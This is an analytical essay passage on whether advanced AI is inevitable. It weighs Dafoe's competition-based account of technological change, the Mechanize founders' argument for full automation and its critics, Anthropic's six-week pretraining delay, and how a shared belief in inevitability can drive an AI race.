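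### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thought scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to criticize and dismiss an argument. In his view, determinists and constructivists could both be right, mainly because they were looking at different scales.

He called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. People, firms and states choose among many technologies and ways of organising for all sorts of reasons. Some choices make them richer or militarily stronger, and those who choose otherwise tend to lose customers, territory or influence unless they imitate more successful rivals. Over a long enough period, the effective arrangements become common even if most people would have preferred something else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an analysis of risks from AI, summarises the point by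 saying that everyone may be free locally to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but competition constrains the outcome at large scale.

Dafoe cites Heilbroner for the idea that technology develops cumulatively, and their arguments complement each other. Heilbroner's prerequisites limit what people can build at a given time, and the competition Dafoe describes gives them a reason to build it. Heilbroner left open where a society's interest in developing technology comes from, and a dangerous neighbour is one plausible source. Heilbroner's market, in which a mill owner with a cheaper process forces others to follow, is the economic form of the same competition.

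This also explains the Middle Eastern carts better than the idea of a single avenue does. If camels really were cheaper, merchants who kept their carts would have lost business to those who didn't. Competition favours whatever works best under local conditions, which need not be the more advanced-looking machine.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) offers some theoretical support for Dafoe's emphasis on selection. In its model, a society can obtain more resources by improving its existing technology or by expanding the range of possible solutions it searches. Both routes require strong selection pressure, meaning that more effective variants must be considerably more likely to survive and spread. Chance variation helps only when this pressure is also present. The model therefore counts against the idea that technology grows by itself, but it doesn't measure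 how strong selection pressure has been in any actual society.

The mechanism does not ensure a good outcome. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Dafoe's theory isn't technological determinism by Bimber's test, because it explains change mainly by rivalry among firms and states, and people created both markets and states. Dafoe treats it as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows constructivist explanations. Competition selects for performance rather than for a particular design, so it may not settle choices like the one between the two kinds of automatic machine tool.

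### When competition constrains

The mechanism in Dafoe's theory depends on rivalry between societies. Japanese armies used large numbers of guns in the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns then unified the country, closed it to most foreigners and restricted gunmaking, and Japanese military technology changed little for some two hundred years. Historians disagree about how far Japan really gave up the gun, but it clearly stopped keeping pace with Europe. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan had a new government, a conscript army and its first railway. Dafoe's theory accounts for both the long period of little change and the rapid change that followed, but it also implies that a society without serious rivals can go its own way for a very long time.

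The advantage has to be large as well. Suppose that a tenth of the world economy adopts a technique, the rest refuses it, and nobody changes their mind. If the adopters grow at 3 percent a year and everyone else at 2 percent, the adopters' share after *t* years is

0.1 × 1.03ᵗ / (0.1 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.9 × 1.02ᵗ)

After a century the adopters' share is about 23 percent, so those who refused still produce more than three quarters of the world's output. If the adopters grow at 5 percent instead, their share reaches about 67 percent. War can act much faster than economic growth, since a state may lose its independence in a single campaign. Competition therefore explains the spread of rifles well, but not the spread of technologies with small or doubtful benefits.

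Finally, the rivals must fail to reach an agreement or to keep it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the defences they could deploy against ballistic missiles, though each had strong reasons to want an edge over the other. Each could check on the other by satellite, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But it restrained deployment much more than research, and both countries kept studying missile defence throughout.

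## Whether the argument shows that advanced AI is inevitable

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. It will come in a certain order, after the technologies it depends on.
2. It will come at all, whatever people decide.
3. It will come by a certain date.
4. It will have a certain social result, such as the end of most paid work.

Strictly speaking, the inevitability claim is only that advanced AI will eventually be developed. Heilbroner's sequence claim is about the order in which technologies appear, and his shaping claim is about how machines affect a society that has already adopted them.

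A prediction that advanced AI will come is not very informative without a date. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone builds it. The chance that it exists within twenty years is then 64 percent. If a treaty cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the twenty-year chance would fall to 18 percent. Over five hundred years, even the lower rate gives a 99 percent chance. The prediction that AI will come eventually is therefore probably right with or without the treaty, but the treaty would still matter a great deal to everyone alive when governments signed it.

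The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, takes roughly this view. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but can slow its development. They proposed delaying it until 2040.

Dates are also hard to predict. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, a forecaster who thinks most growth eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve that levels off to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

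### The Mechanize argument

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a much stronger claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. Their argument has five steps:

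1. **Technologies depend on earlier ones.** Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. **Invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist.** In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The founders also cite Bell and Gray's telephones of 1876. Using Nvidia's revenue, the founders infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
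3. **Isolated societies converge.** The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.
4. **Bans fail when a technology offers something irreplaceable.** Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.
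5. **AI offers an advantage of this kind.** It could in principle do any task, so a country that rejects it will fall far behind. AI that replaces workers will also beat AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

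Heilbroner had already argued much of the case for the first two steps in 1967. He too used simultaneous invention as evidence and cited Merton for it. But he limited his sequence to societies that want to develop such a technology. Barnett and colleagues replace that condition with competition, which they argue will force even a country that doesn't want AI to adopt it. This is closer to Dafoe's theory, in which rivalry forces people to copy whatever works, than to anything in Heilbroner's essay.

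They mention neither man, so the resemblance is no evidence that they had read either. People who write about AI seem to encounter Heilbroner mostly second-hand. For example, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism, which cites Heilbroner.

The third step improves on Heilbroner's appeal to parallel scientific cultures, because the Aztecs and the Spanish really were independent of each other. Their similarities suggest that large farming societies tend to find some of the same solutions, but not that they find them at the same time. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia. Convergence this slow supports a claim about what people will invent eventually, but not about whether a technology will arrive this decade or in the next millennium.

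The GPT-4 example is meant to show that the wait is now short, but it is a single case. Nvidia's revenue is also an odd measure of what was possible, because it depends on how many chips people want to buy as well as how many Nvidia can supply. If the computing power existed partly because people wanted to train AI, the example depends on the condition that Heilbroner stated and Mechanize left out.

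Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to think it false. However, if the engineers it recruits can hasten full automation, the date of automation isn't fixed, and other people might be able to delay it.

### Objections to Mechanize

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*, published on the Cosmos Institute's website. He accepts that technologies have prerequisites and that several people often invent the same thing, but denies that this determines what people build next. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to make bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattacks likewise need not come after new means of attack. Neither requires the other, so people can choose which to develop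 first.

Drago also points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago is unconvinced because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The toys support Mechanize on one point, since they suggest that an isolated society discovered the wheel for itself. But they also support Drago, since that society barely used the wheel, much as people in the Middle East gave up their carts.

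In the failed bans that Mechanize cites, Britain was trying to stop other countries from copying existing machines, and the American government was trying to stop the spread of encryption methods that programmers already knew. Copying is usually much easier than inventing, so these failures are weak evidence about whether people could hold back something nobody has built yet.

Some attempts to stop copying have also lasted a long time. China kept the secret of raising silkworms from the Mediterranean world until the sixth century AD, although people there had been buying silk for centuries. Nuclear weapons are Mechanize's main example of a technology too useful to forgo. Efforts to prevent their spread have not fully succeeded, since nine countries have them today, but many more could build them and have not, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made.

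Barnett and colleagues respond to cases like these by arguing that bans only delay a technology. They apply this to human cloning, which they admit looks like a real counterexample. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, they say, and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This is a reasonable point about cloning, but if a delay of any length counts as a failure, no ban can ever succeed, because someone might always break it later. Drago makes a similar objection, calling their position unfalsifiable because they can say that any technology people have declined to develop was not decisive enough. They could meet this objection by listing in advance the technologies that would bring large and rapid advantages, so that others could check whether people ever hold back from one.

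A delay may also be enough for people who worry about losing control of advanced AI, since they mostly ask for time to make it safe. If safety research needs fifteen years, a ban that fails after twenty would still allow enough time to finish it.

Mechanize concedes that people can restrain a technology when a good substitute exists, and gives this as the reason American nuclear power declined. Drago replies that people can create substitutes on purpose. Governments subsidised renewable energy for decades before it could compete with coal, and he wants a similar effort to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a solar farm and a coal plant sell the same electricity, while an employer who buys an AI assistant still has to pay the worker. Assistive AI would therefore have to make people much more productive, or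 governments would have to tax or restrict AI that replaces them.

Even if someone is certain to build very capable AI, it doesn't follow that machines will do every job. Heilbroner noted that labour-saving machinery has little appeal where labour is cheap. If automation pushed wages down, employers would have less reason to replace the remaining workers, although the price of machines might fall even faster. Some customers may also prefer a human teacher or nurse.

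Another objection is that very small causes sometimes change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different judgment might have led to a nuclear war and set technology back by generations. This refutes the literal claim that the future will be roughly the same whatever anyone chooses. It is a much weaker objection to the more careful claim that AI will arrive as long as industrial civilisation survives. Few choices could change as much as Petrov's. If Bell had given up on the telephone, for example, Gray would probably have developed it instead.

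The journalist Garrison Lovely attacks the inevitability claim in a Guardian article that he excerpts on his site, Obsolete. He criticizes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as it can. Mechanize is not one of his targets. Lovely says that Altman and the accelerationists treat invention as a fact of nature, when it is the product of human choices under powerful pressures. Barnett and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this. They don't deny that people make the choices, but they think that the pressures push enough people the same way, so the disagreement is about whether people can change the pressures.

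### What a six-week delay can show

A recent decision by Anthropic, a leading AI company, helps to show what a single firm can and can't do about the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He also wrote that he would not simply stop building AI, because stopping would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

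In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

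In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

A six-week pause by one company might delay a dangerous capability by only a few days. Suppose company A would reach the capability on June 1 and company B on June 4. If only A pauses for six weeks, B gets there first, and the capability arrives three days later than it would have. If B was already ahead, A's pause causes no delay. If both companies pause, the delay may be as long as six weeks, though it would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep improving other parts of the process while pretraining is on hold.

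The delay therefore shows that a leading company can put off a major step without being forced to by rivals, regulators or an accident, which counts against the idea that competition dictates every decision. But one company's delay would probably have little effect on when advanced AI arrives, whether or not joint control is possible, so a small effect wouldn't be evidence that companies or governments acting together would also fail. Anthropic had made much the same point about its own position, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

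Anthropic has said that a joint pause would need all the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The comparison is useful but probably too hopeful. Inspectors can count missiles, and perhaps large data centres, but would struggle much more to tell whether a few researchers have found a more efficient way to train a model.

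Someone would also have to enforce any restraint on AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry can't restrain itself, since Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his company's financial interests. He writes that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. This is close to Heilbroner's view that the force of technology would remain a problem until the public had far more control over it.

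Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much control is possible. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. If China refused to slow down no matter what others offered, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Both men accept that competition matters a great deal, but they differ over whether governments can agree to limit it.

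### Belief in inevitability as a cause

If enough people believe a technology is inevitable, the belief can affect what happens. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses into themes, one of which was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

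Leach argues that senators took this idea from industry witnesses and that it made slowing AI seem out of the question. The quotations show that both groups held the belief, but not who got it from whom. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but on the study's own list, only eight of the 21 witnesses are solely in that category, and five more had other present or past ties to the industry.

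Believing that AI is coming also did not stop Blumenthal from trying to regulate it. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for companies that develop advanced models. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), published in Technology and Society, the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains that Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as an outside force acting on society. Yet Sanders responds to AI by proposing higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. A politician can believe that AI is coming and still think that its social results are undecided.

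Amodei's recent essays fit this pattern too. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and finds that both present artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, as historically inevitable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers and governments will largely determine how dangerous AI turns out to be. He treats AI's arrival as settled, but he thinks its date can be shifted somewhat and its results depend heavily on people's choices.

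Fisher and Severini are more concerned with how the belief affects companies and governments. They trace the idea to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first. Anyone who finds this convincing has a strong reason to race. Fisher and Severini write that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Jedlička compares beliefs about AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. The term for this, a self-fulfilling prophecy, comes from Merton. Mechanize uses his work on simultaneous invention to argue that the future is fixed.

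Whether the belief can have this effect depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each value the outcomes as follows:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each company's best outcome is for both to slow down, and its worst is to slow down alone. If a company thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A company that thinks racing is inevitable will race, so if both companies believe this, their belief will come true. Better information about each other's plans could change the outcome without changing what either company wants.

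Now suppose that racing while the other slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does, and changing people's beliefs won't help. Only penalties, or some other change in the payoffs, would make slowing down worthwhile. Fisher and Severini's argument therefore works best if the leading companies would prefer to slow down together. There is some evidence that many of their employees would. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes a 2026 letter signed by employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is harder to know whether the companies themselves would pass up a clear lead.

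Zachary's historical example is the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Leo Szilard, who wrote most of the letter, feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the warning helped start the Manhattan Project. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that there was no German bomb to race against. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.
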